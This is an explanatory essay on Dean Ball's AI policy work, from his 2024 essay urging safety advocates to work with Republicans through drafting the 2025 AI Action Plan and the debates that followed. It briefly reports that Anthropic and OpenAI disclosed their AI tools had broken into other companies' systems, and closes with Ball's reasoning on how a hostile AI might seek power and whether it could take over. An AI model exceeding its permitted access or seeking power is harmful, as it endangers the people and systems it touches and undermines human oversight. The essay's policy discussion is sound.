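# Dean Ball between the AI safety community and the Trump White House

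## Ball's case for working with Republicans, November 2024 to April 2025

Dean W. Ball is an American writer on artificial intelligence policy. He was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, while working at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates science policy. He has also worked at think tanks, including the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. Since January 2024 he has written Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. He joined OpenAI in 2026 and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, continues to write publicly in an independent voice.

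Since November 2024, Ball has also argued that the AI safety community should work with Republicans on narrow, specific issues. This community consists of the researchers, organisations and advocates who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as AI help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI systems.

Ball takes those risks seriously, but worry about the proposed remedies is what brought him into the field. In a December 2024 podcast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, he recalled that two years earlier he had been doing something completely different. Then he saw proposals that "would involve enormous amounts of government control". Regulation, he felt, had already sapped innovation in the physical world, and AI was about to become the banner for doing the same to the digital one. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047,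 a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models write and follow safety plans. (He supported its successor, SB 53, a year later.)

Many safety advocates dreaded Donald Trump's return to office because the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110. President Biden had signed the order in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to report to the government on their safety testing. Some Republicans also wanted to disband the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news from a safety point of view, wrote in *AI #91* (2024) that the bill and the order's reporting rules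 had been the only serious American efforts to make frontier developers transparent.

### The essay

Ball published *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* in Hyperdimensional within days of the election. He thought there was a reasonably high chance that Trump would be president when someone built "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term Ball dislikes, for AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Even if nobody did, he thought the fastest progress yet would very probably come during Trump's term. That alone would be reason for advocates to learn to talk to the new administration, but Ball also held that Trump and his party were "far better positioned" than the Democrats to take major AI risks seriously.

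Ball criticised the Democrats for treating every policy as a vehicle for every cause. He called this "everything is everything" liberalism, and the columnist Ezra Klein calls it "everything-bagel" liberalism. Under this approach, a programme to build semiconductor factories in America also has to serve the climate, racial justice and union employment. Such programmes run late, but on AI, Ball was more concerned that the approach turns everything into a cultural fight. This makes it harder to reach narrow agreements between the parties or engage seriously with technical questions.

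Ball's main example was the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. He quoted its taxonomy of bias (systemic, computational and statistical, human-cognitive). He also quoted its advice that developers and corporate users consult trade associations, environmental groups, end users and many others about trade-offs involving equity, the planet and the economy before they release or adopt a system. The framework did not trouble him much as a voluntary guide, but he worried that a document written to cover every conceivable harm was turning into equally broad law. Biden's order and the White House's guidance to agencies pointed to it, and so did state bills, some of which made it a minimum standard for compliance. Ball doubted that such a diffuse approach would ever get to the hard scientific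 problems, such as alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them). He also thought it had already turned a large part of the Republican Party against the words "AI safety".

To explain this difference between the parties, Ball borrowed an argument from the economist Sam Hammond's *The EA case for Trump 2024*, written before the election. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in AI safety come from it.) Hammond quoted the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who call the Democratic Party a "coalition of social groups" and the Republican Party a "vehicle for an ideological movement". In their account, Democratic leaders offer concrete measures to each group, while Republican leaders pledge loyalty to broad values. Ball gave as an example the Republican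 platform's only substantive line on AI, which supported development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Ball argued that catastrophic risk from AI was still mostly theoretical, so it called for science more than strict regulation. Republicans who accepted that it deserved study "could be inclined to hire good technical talent and let them cook", and to form working partnerships with the frontier companies. Ball saw hopeful signs that Trump's circle was open to this. Trump had voiced worries about AI in interviews and could see from polls that voters shared them. He was close to Elon Musk, who had surely put the case to him. His daughter Ivanka had promoted *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series on the approach of AGI. Vice President Harris, by contrast, had described deepfakes and facial recognition as "existential" threats, which Ball saw as another example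 of the everything-bagel habit.

Ball wrote that the essay described an opportunity and was not a prediction. He expected the administration's overall AI policy to be sceptical of regulation. He set aside Trump's other policies, including those on trade and immigration that some readers thought would be disastrous for AI on their own. He also wrote that the good outcome would not happen "by default". Many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or as another attempt at "big tech censorship", and he thought they were not entirely wrong. Success would take effort, statesmanship and probably compromise. He called the safety movement "largely mood affiliated with the left", meaning that its positions follow from its sympathies. "Can they forge narrow and tactical alliances on specific issues?" he asked. "Or is everything about everything to them, too?"

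### How much the theory of parties can carry

Hammond made the structural argument more fully than Ball. He argued that because the risks of AGI are theoretical, no organised group has yet suffered from them, so a party that answers to organised groups will drift towards the AI issues those groups do care about, such as discrimination. A party driven by ideas, he said, can act without pressure from such groups. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the crash programme for Covid vaccines in Trump's first term, which no lobby had asked for and which came out of the convictions of the libertarian economists on Trump's staff. But he said Republicans do better only "to the extent a policy issue can be made consistent with conservative principles".

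The argument depends mostly on that condition. In *Ideological Republicans and Group Interest Democrats*, Grossmann and Hopkins describe a Republican base that prizes "doctrinal purity" and a general conservative preference for smaller government. Such a party can move fast when a policy fits its doctrine, and it will resist a remedy that looks like regulation. Warp Speed was an easy case because it paid industry and loosened rules. Public money for alignment research resembles it, unlike a duty on companies to report their safety tests. Ball wanted the administration to research, evaluate "and if need be" mitigate major AI risks. The theory gives decent reason to expect Republican support for the research but, if anything, reason to expect resistance to mitigation by law.

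"Let them cook" is also doubtful because it assumes a party at ease with experts. In a later book, *Polarized by Degrees*, Grossmann and Hopkins themselves describe voters who respect scientific expertise as alienated from a Republican Party given to populist attacks. The theory may also be out of date. Grossmann said on a podcast for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that most of the change in the parties since 2016 fitted it. But PRRI's *What Unites Republicans May Be Changing. Same With Democrats*, written during Trump's first impeachment, argued the opposite, that Republicans were increasingly organising around identity groups while Democrats grew more ideological.

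Oddly, hardly any of Ball's evidence on Trump concerns party structure. Musk's friendship and Ivanka Trump's reading are facts about access to one man. They might well matter more than anything in Grossmann and Hopkins, but such access can end suddenly, and an advocate can infer little from it about what Republicans in general will do.

Mowshowitz disputed the other half of the comparison, Ball's account of the Biden order. In *AI #90* (2024), about a week after the election, he wrote that the order Ball dismissed was "dramatically different" from the one he had read, which centred on reporting by the major labs and on building government competence. He acknowledged the progressive material but found it "bizarre" to treat it as central, and he called such rhetoric "exactly how the well gets poisoned". He has a point about Ball's evidence, since the passages Ball quoted come from the NIST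 framework and not from the order. Mowshowitz agreed that plenty in the framework should go, but an administration that disliked it could rewrite it on its first day without also scrapping the reporting rules.

### Setting the other policies aside

Ball left trade, immigration and other issues out of his case. That is easier to defend for his claim that advocates should bring a narrow request to the people now in power, since they can ask for alignment funding whatever they think of tariffs. But he also claimed that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to handle major AI risks, and that comparison has to count everything that changes those risks.

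Several contemporaries thought the other policies did change them. Mowshowitz listed high-skilled immigration and tariffs on AI chips among the things he would watch, because both directly affect who builds advanced AI and where. Nathan Labenz, who hosted The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?*, had interviewed Hammond sympathetically before the election but still declined to support Trump, citing US-China relations, Trump's leadership style and the need for a positive-sum outlook in the AI era. If the greatest danger is two powers racing each other with systems neither can control, then foreign policy is AI safety policy. Ball did not deny this but said it was not his subject, which is fair for a short essay but leaves "far better positioned" unproved.

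### Three early answers

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, took up Ball's argument within two weeks. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), by Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and phgubbins, cites him for the view that Republicans are less prone to everything-bagel politics. It also reports that AE Studio staff had met over several months with representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. The staff explained the basics first, including how little anyone understands about the inside of an AI model, and held off on specific requests. Once the Republicans understood this, they reported, they began proposing measures themselves, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute. Lawmakers also warmed to a Manhattan Project-scale effort on alignment.

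This is the best evidence from the period in Ball's favour, but it is weak. AE Studio was describing its own meetings, named nobody, and was promoting the kind of unconventional research it does itself, as it openly said. People can also show interest in a meeting without acting on it afterwards. The post said bluntly that the incoming government would not tolerate safety measures that made AI systems noticeably less capable, so to win Republican support, advocates should look for techniques that made the systems both safer and more useful.

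AE Studio's survey earlier that year also quantified what Ball called "mood affiliated". More than 98% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers who answered did not identify as conservative. The figure pools both groups, so it doesn't describe alignment researchers alone, but it makes Ball's closing question partly one of staffing. AE Studio found that lawmakers opened up to people they recognised as their own. It called for genuine conservatives to do the talking, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be", but hardly any existed.

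Mowshowitz partly accepted the label. He conceded in November that many in the field leaned left, some in more than attitude, but said that others did not and would work with anyone willing to listen. Many of them already agreed with free-marketeers on housing, energy and growth. A week later, while endorsing AE Studio's post, he acknowledged that most of the field would not compromise on the conservative positions it found abhorrent.

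Mowshowitz was warmer about Ball's detailed proposals that same week. Ball now wanted any replacement for Biden's order to keep its reporting requirements in substance, and a much narrower document in place of the NIST framework. He proposed a law requiring frontier companies to publish their safety policies and the intended behaviour of their models, and then keep to what they had published, though no regulator would approve the documents. He also wanted preemption, a federal rule that blocks state laws on the same subject. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the list and noticed that the transparency law looked remarkably like the core of SB 1047, which Ball had fought. They disagreed on two points. Ball would wait before giving anyone power to act on catastrophic risk, though he expected machines to surpass human intellect within a few years. Mowshowitz would accept preemption only if Congress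 passed adequate rules of its own, since otherwise it would merely stop states from acting.

Jon Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America with good connections among Washington Republicans, gave a less encouraging forecast when he joined Ball and Lee on 16 December. He said someone like the incoming vice president, JD Vance, would name China as the top AI threat, then censorship, then probably the economic effects, and perhaps others before "AI safety". He said existential risk was "not very compelling" in Washington as a reason to act, and that any proposal to pause AI or restrict models above a certain size would lose to the argument from national security. Ball then tried a smaller version of his November idea, asking whether Republicans could accept a narrower field, perhaps called "AI security", and let the scientists work without interference. Askonas saw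 plenty of room for technical research, with a useful role for NIST, but he called the frameworks proposed for political control over AI development "terrifying".

At the end of that recording, Ball said he now thought existential-risk advocates had owed their influence under Biden to timing. He thought either party would have listened to them about as much if it had held the White House when ChatGPT appeared, and that both had since become less receptive. If so, the difference in party structure explains less than he had argued in his essay a month before. He kept the broader idea, though. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, he said that AI "doomers" were more at home on the right, because progressive critics of technology could not believe that big companies were about to build anything important.

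### The first months

Ball did not say in his essay how to tell whether the opportunity was closing. Mowshowitz had proposed two tests, the fate of the AI Safety Institute and what Trump did with the Biden order. If Trump repealed the order without replacing its core provisions, things would look "rather grim"; a narrow new order that kept the reporting rules would be a great sign.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, it effectively ended the safety-testing requirements. *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2025) described the week as a turn towards "relentless innovation". The new order failed Mowshowitz's test. It also went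 against Ball's advice, which had put keeping the reporting requirements first. The institute survived into the spring, so that question stayed open.

In February, Vance told governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", Platformer reports. He said that excessive regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that companies asking for rules might only be trying to crush their competitors. Ball had expected scepticism of regulation and said so. But the speech was still a setback for him, because Vance did not separate regulation from the scientific study of major risks, and Ball's whole case depended on Republicans learning to do so.

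This counts against the structural theory, though it doesn't refute an argument that its author had called conditional, and three months is a short trial. Hammond had cited polling in which 64% of Republicans backed Biden's order as proof that AI safety was not a partisan matter, but Trump repealed the order anyway. In April 2025, Arjun concluded in *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* that writers like Hammond had relied too much on the party's historical tendencies and given too little weight to Trump himself. Hammond's official position was still "too soon to tell". Ball went to work at OSTP that same month.

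## Ball's four months at the White House and the AI Action Plan

Ball got the job through the detailed proposals he had published soon after the election. People joining the administration read them and got in touch, he recalled in an exit interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He also began talking with Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to direct OSTP, who had been the government's chief technology officer in the first term. Kratsios asked whether he would join the government, and Ball said yes. The paperwork took months because Congress gives OSTP a tiny budget and the office borrows much of its staff from other agencies, universities and nonprofits.

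Ball started in mid-April 2025 as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, according to a report at the time by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Kratsios mainly wanted him to lead the drafting of a strategy for American "dominance" in AI, which Trump had told OSTP to produce early in his term. When Ball announced the move in Hyperdimensional, he warned readers that his earlier essays did not necessarily represent administration policy.

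Several people senior to Ball contributed to the plan. Kratsios signed its introduction with David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, worked alongside Ball at OSTP. Ball thanked Sacks and Krishnan when he left, but he has not said who changed what.

### Holding the pen

Ball spent much of his first two weeks writing a complete draft of the Action Plan. He knew roughly what he wanted, and his notes from the government's public consultation in February were already close to it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that by late April the text was between two-thirds and three-quarters of what the White House eventually published, though he compared it to a blurry picture that the agencies then sharpened. "Of course I was not the sole author," he wrote in Hyperdimensional a month after leaving,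 but he had handled the drafting from start to finish.

In Ball's account, writing the plan was easier than clearance, which meant getting the affected agencies to agree by a fixed date. The White House itself runs few programmes and awards few grants. Its main power is to call meetings, and a staffer who wants something from a meeting has to settle it privately with each agency beforehand. Ball called his first meeting "a disaster", saved by a more experienced colleague from the West Wing. He began rehearsing with a language model, which played a sceptical agency lawyer. White House computers could not run language models, so he used one elsewhere, describing each idea in general terms and never showing it the draft.

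Ball's most consequential decision, which his superiors approved, was to show each agency, in most cases, only the parts of the plan that concerned it, since otherwise "a lot of cool ideas might have gotten squashed". Normally every agency with a stake in a policy comments on all of it. Ball could limit the review because the plan was a set of recommendations that Trump did not sign and that bound nobody. Ball also led the drafting of three executive orders that Trump signed on the same day. Those orders did bind federal employees, and they went through the ordinary review.

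So one drafter could decide much of the wording but had very little control over what happened next. Ball wrote that staff in most White House offices have "no shalls at their disposal, only shoulds". Their influence depends on whether others think the president is behind them and on how useful they make themselves. He compared the job to hanging from the hull of an enormous ship and trying to cut through to the engine room with a butter knife.

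He did not learn much about the frontier AI companies either. Researchers who had talked to him freely became nervous once he worked for the government, and their employers' policy staff sat in on briefings. Any official who asked more than nine outside parties the same question also had to go through a lengthy approval process under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Ball left thinking he might have known more about the companies before he joined the White House.

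### The safety items

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. Ball described it as a to-do list for the federal government. Under each heading, a short paragraph sets out an aim and a few bullet points assign tasks. The full text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, contains no budget figure for any of the safety items.

The AI Action Plan's most ambitious research item concerns interpretability, control and robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail). The plan acknowledged that nobody understands well how frontier models work internally, and argued that this makes them hard to trust in defence, where lives are at stake. It asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, to launch a programme on all three problems with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also called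 for the same subjects to have priority in the next national research plan, and for a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. This is close to the "let them cook" approach of Ball's November essay. DARPA can fund research without a new law, but the Action Plan did not require it to spend any particular sum.

A second group of tasks was meant to build what the plan called an evaluations ecosystem, without requiring developers to evaluate anything. NIST and CAISI were to publish guidance so that agencies could test AI systems for their own purposes. CAISI was to hold meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation were to invest in places to test systems safely. Regulators "should explore", over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law.

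The plan also gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI was to examine Chinese and other adversaries' models for hidden backdoors, and to recruit leading researchers. More than fifteen of the plan's recommended actions name the centre. The fate of the AI Safety Institute was Mowshowitz's first test, and this was a better result than he had reason to expect in November. But CAISI was to test American models "in partnership with" their developers. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing, reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he told it to make voluntary agreements with companies, which could therefore decline to take part.

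The plan comes closest to compulsion on biosecurity. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers, and careful suppliers screen the customer and check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. The plan called for requiring every institution that receives federal research money to use only suppliers that do this, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". OSTP was to bring suppliers together to share data on suspicious customers. The threat of losing federal grants gives the government leverage over universities, but not over privately funded laboratories or suppliers willing to forgo federally funded customers. Ball had praised the Biden administration's 2024 rules on the subject and played a substantial part in rewriting them. In his exit interview, he said the stronger version should be out "pretty soon".

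The tasks on incident response are the most bureaucratic. NIST and CAISI were to work with industry so that teams that respond to cyberattacks would also have standards and equipment for AI failures. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to amend its playbooks, the standard instructions for federal agencies in an emergency, so that security officers would consult AI specialists. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. Agencies can do all this under their existing powers. Again, the plan did not require AI companies to report incidents to anyone.

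The only condition the plan sets for developers of frontier language models concerns politics. The government was to buy only from companies whose models were objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". One of the accompanying orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", put this into effect. The order also included a little of Ball's transparency agenda, because developers could comply by publishing information about their models. Ball expected them to release test results and the documents describing how a model should behave.

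He also thought opinion on the right was changing. A year earlier, he said, many on the right would have dismissed loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff". Now some of the same people, worried about hidden bias, were asking how anyone could know what values a model held or what it would do. He repeated his prediction that the Republican Party might become the better home for AI safety. Ball had just left on excellent terms with his colleagues, which may have influenced his impression, but he was describing how people could come to worry about the problem independently of the AI safety community.

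### Deregulation and silence

The AI Action Plan opens with deregulation. It praises Trump for rescinding the Biden order, which it says had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". OSTP was to ask the public which federal regulations held AI back, and the White House budget office was to work with agencies on repealing them. The Federal Trade Commission was to review investigations begun under Biden, and its past orders and settlements, for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation. NIST was to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Ball had wanted a narrower framework and got something like it. He had also wanted the Biden order's reporting rules, but his own plan followed Trump and did not restore them.

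Safety advocates worried more about the plan's provisions on state laws, because Congress had passed no federal law to replace those laws. The budget office was to have agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, and limit funding if the state's rules might make the funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The AI Action Plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define the word.

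It is unclear how much of a threat this was. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) found it hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding that states stood to lose, and doubted that the commission's authority over telecommunications could support broad preemption. He welcomed the section as a retreat from the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just voted down 99 to 1. The retreat did not last, as *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House's page of AI measures, lists an order of 11 December 2025 directed at state AI laws.

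The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear in the plan's three chapters. The plan includes "control" as a research topic, which the House committee's staff explained as keeping AI systems under human control. When the plan applies "alignment" to AI models, it refers to whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. For advocates who mainly fear that people will lose control of AI systems, the plan offers a research programme but does not set out what the government would do if the research failed.

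In June 2026 Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had written the plan for two audiences, the Washington of 2025 and the same officials in a near future when they took advanced AI more seriously. He hoped they would then reread it differently. Under one bullet point, the Pentagon would secure priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency. Ball said this referred obliquely to the military commandeering the country's data centres, in language mundane enough for people to miss it. He conceded that the plan was "relatively silent" on how to govern AI. He said opinion inside the administration had made the subject difficult, and he thought much of it belonged in legislation, which a plan for the executive branch could not supply.

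This seems to have got contentious ideas past sceptical colleagues, but it also meant that the people with the most power were the least likely to notice them. Ball observed that a cabinet secretary facing an alarming new model doesn't stop to consult the AI Action Plan. He wished he had written more, and more openly, about what to do when things became frightening.

### Leaving

Ball left on 11 August 2025, Dille reported for MeriTalk, less than three weeks after the plan came out and about four months after he had started. In his farewell post, Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*, he wrote that he had no policy disagreement with the administration and that nobody had pushed him out. He left mainly because he thought others were better suited to the daily work of carrying out the plan. He also thought he would be more useful outside government, since the plan relied on private organisations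 to develop much of AI governance and he wanted to help build it as an independent writer whose ideas faced public criticism. He and his wife were also expecting their first child. He joined the Foundation for American Innovation as a senior fellow.

There is no reason to doubt this account, which he repeated at length in interviews. Still, the plan had no legal force and was now left to people who had not written it. Bullock had said on the day it was published that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

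### What agencies had done by late 2026

The House Science Committee reviewed the plan's progress when Kratsios testified on 14 January 2026. Its briefing paper lists funding for some of the science items. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of automated laboratories and had put $75 million into open AI models for scientists, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. The paper says the plan "recommends" work on interpretability, incident response and DNA screening, but mentions no new programme or budget for these safety items. The committee had approved a bill directing NIST to support technical standards for DNA screening, but it was not yet law.

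Five months later Ball estimated that agencies had completed 30 to 40% of the whole list, which he thought "pretty good" for eleven months. Because some of the work was classified, outsiders cannot check the figure, and the DARPA programme may have got further than the committee's paper suggests. He singled out successes in connecting large electricity users to the grid, military use of AI, support for manufacturing start-ups and AI adoption generally, but none in safety. He also praised the administration's work on nuclear power, though he said it did not come directly from the plan.

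Testing has advanced the most, but it has moved away from the arrangement Ball had drafted. By June 2026 an executive order had set up voluntary tests of frontier models 30 days before release. The intelligence agencies, mainly the National Security Agency, were to run the tests, and most of the details were to be secret. Ball objected to the secrecy, though he also thought senior officials were reinventing parts of the plan, including outside evaluations and technical expertise in government. In late July NIST launched a service that grades models in selected areas on data it keeps private, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. A week later the White House settled the details of its tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed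 that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that autumn that the White House had kept the testing framework private. CAISI had meanwhile gained another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had by November asked the center's officials to report informally to one of the president's offices.

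## How safety advocates answered, July 2025 to February 2026

Most safety advocates who commented on the AI Action Plan in its first days liked it more than they had expected to. After months of speeches like Vance's in Paris, they had been prepared for a plan that ignored the risks altogether. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, published that week in the newsletter Transformer, quotes several of them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, called the plan "cautiously promising". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it. Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, said the plan was well received because it treats safety and innovation as compatible. The items on research, CAISI and DNA screening drew the most praise, along with the plan's support for location checks on advanced chips, which would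 help enforce export controls.

Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, was less enthusiastic. He saw steps in the right direction but called the plan "at best a start" and regretted that it did not openly discuss loss of control. Transformer added that companies still had no duty to evaluate their models, and that the promised research might amount to little more than lip service.

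Mowshowitz gave the most detailed favourable verdict in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, which went through the plan item by item and found the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". His usual complaint was that a provision was too weak to achieve its aim. He worried more about the rule on biased models and the pressure on state laws, because officials could stretch the wording. He doubted that the people who had to approve the plan would have accepted a much better one. He also guessed that its drafters were preparing for AGI as best they could without saying so, which is close to what Ball said eleven months later.

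### Whether the rhetoric mattered

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues, disagreed sharply in the discussion under the post. He thought the plan was close to the worst policy work he had seen. It opened by declaring a race for global dominance and promised the winner a golden age, but did not mention that the winner might lose control of what it had built. He compared himself to an analyst who has spent a career trying to prevent nuclear war and whose colleagues applaud a plan to triple the arsenal because it also mentions iodine tablets.

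The quarrel mixed up three questions: whether the proposals were good, whether agencies would carry them out, and whether praising them helped an administration hostile to much safety work.

Habryka went through the plan's proposals by heading and marked about half the headings as bad. He thought new American chip factories were the worst idea, because the world's dependence on a few chipmakers offers the best leverage for any future agreement to slow down. He liked the research on AI control and the tasks on incident response, but thought they mattered little compared with the rest. Mowshowitz judged the plan against what this administration might otherwise have published, and Habryka against what would reduce the danger, so they can both be right. But a reader who saw only the words "pretty good" could easily mistake the first judgement for the second, and Habryka complained about this.

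He argued that the plan's rhetoric would shape its implementation, because the plan had almost no force of its own and most of its items were vague. He expected officials to interpret those items in the spirit of the opening pages and drop whatever got in the way of the race. Another commenter also doubted the plan would be carried out, because it recommended many difficult things while the rest of the administration was working against it on energy, science, foreign talent and alliances. These doubts have held up fairly well, since the House Science Committee's review six months later mentioned no new money for the safety items.

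Mowshowitz conceded part of the case after a conversation with Habryka. He wrote that he should have said more plainly that the rhetoric and the administration's overall policy path were terrible, and that he would do so in future. Another reader urged him not to, arguing that it would only contaminate his message with partisanship. Countless people already commented on whether Trump was good or bad, this reader said, while very few could explain what agencies were supposed to do under the plan. The same reader thought any concession to safety advocates was remarkable because they had almost no political capital, since their opponents had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on relationships with the people now in power.

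That is sensible advice about how one writer should use his influence, but it doesn't answer Habryka's point. Habryka used the rhetoric to predict what officials would do, and a Republican could make the same prediction.

### Praise and good faith

The hardest question to settle was whether praise helped. One commenter suspected that some advocates were acting happy in public, hoping to get more of the same. When Mowshowitz defended his verdict again in his weekly survey, another reader answered that cooperation "isn't getting us anything much of value". If Republican policy after Trump looked anything like this plan, that reader would favour less cooperative strategies and want the next Democratic president to repeal and replace it, almost regardless of the partisan consequences.

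The doubters got fresh evidence in October 2025, when David Sacks, who had signed the Action Plan's introduction three months earlier, accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit an established company. Sacks was replying on X to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, who described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. According to Dave Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, the frustration behind the post had been building for months.

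Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal stressing his agreement with Vance, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

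Clark and Amodei stressed common ground and kept their disagreement narrow, much as Ball had advised safety advocates to do, but Sacks still criticized them. His complaint was about state regulation, though, and he did not object to the plan's research and testing items. This fits the party's doctrine, which had already suggested that the administration would tolerate safety research but oppose safety laws. Still, a senior official's readiness to treat a company's stated fear of AI as a commercial trick would make it harder to build the working partnerships Ball had hoped for.

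### Ball outside government

Ball explained his position at length in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin released on 10 December 2025 as *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal...*. Ball defined superintelligence as a system robustly better than humans at all intellectual work. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 80% or perhaps 90%, and thought it might well come within five to ten. He worried about a company worth $50 trillion, and about a future in which a few people collect rents while AI does nearly everything else of economic value.

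He nevertheless thought most regulation premature, because early laws are hard to undo. He gave the example of continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Developers might achieve it by giving models an enormous working memory, which need not change much about how they are governed, or by letting models rewrite their own internal parameters as they go, which would bring different kinds of risk. A law passed now would have to assume one or the other. Wiblin objected that a government that waits until the danger is clear may act too late, and that early rules give it time to learn. Ball answered that he would bet his own money on his picture of the future but needed much more confidence before imposing it on everyone else.

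SB 53, the California law on frontier AI signed in autumn 2025, passed Ball's test. He had opposed its predecessor, SB 1047, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature and partly because it singled out models by how much computing was used to train them. Late amendments brought him closer to supporting it. About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were close. He and SB 1047's supporters had also come to understand each other better. SB 53 still used a computing threshold, which he disliked, but it mainly required developers to disclose how they handled catastrophic risks, and it was far less contentious.

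SB 53 is the clearest case of Ball and the safety community agreeing on a law, and it came from a Democratic state. Ball told Wiblin that he did not see Republicans as the natural home of "SB 53-style bills". He thought movements to pause or stop AI were more likely to find a home on the right, since it distrusts big technology companies and, as he put it, likes a prophet. He was not recommending this. But in November 2024 he had asked advocates to seek narrow, technical agreements with Republicans, and a year later he was describing a right more open to pausing or stopping AI than to modest bills like SB 53.

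He also said he feared that teachers' unions, therapists, actors and others whose work AI threatens would try to take over a government safety regulator and use powers meant for catastrophic risk to protect their jobs. He preferred private bodies that would supervise frontier companies much as bank examiners supervise banks. The government would charter and audit these bodies. He was helping a nonprofit called Fathom develop the idea, which borrows from a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, whose essay had provoked Sacks.

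### The disagreement about extinction

Ball thought it unlikely that an AI would turn on humanity of its own accord, though he didn't put the odds at zero. He told Wiblin that the most successful conquerors of modern times were businesses, so an AI that wanted power would probably try to get rich. He also thought it would take decades to connect AI to enough of the physical world to make a takeover possible. He agreed that a global pause follows from the assumptions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but he rejected those assumptions. He also thought a pause would need surveillance of computing on a scale that would itself be a disaster. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* carried his debate with Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, over banning superintelligence.

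In a later essay, "2023 Or, Why I am Not a Doomer", Ball argued that many safety advocates assume a superintelligence could do anything. Intelligence, he wrote, "is neither omniscience nor omnipotence". In his view, even a hostile AI facing no safeguards would fail to take over the world, because too many of the steps need capital or involve complex systems nobody can predict.

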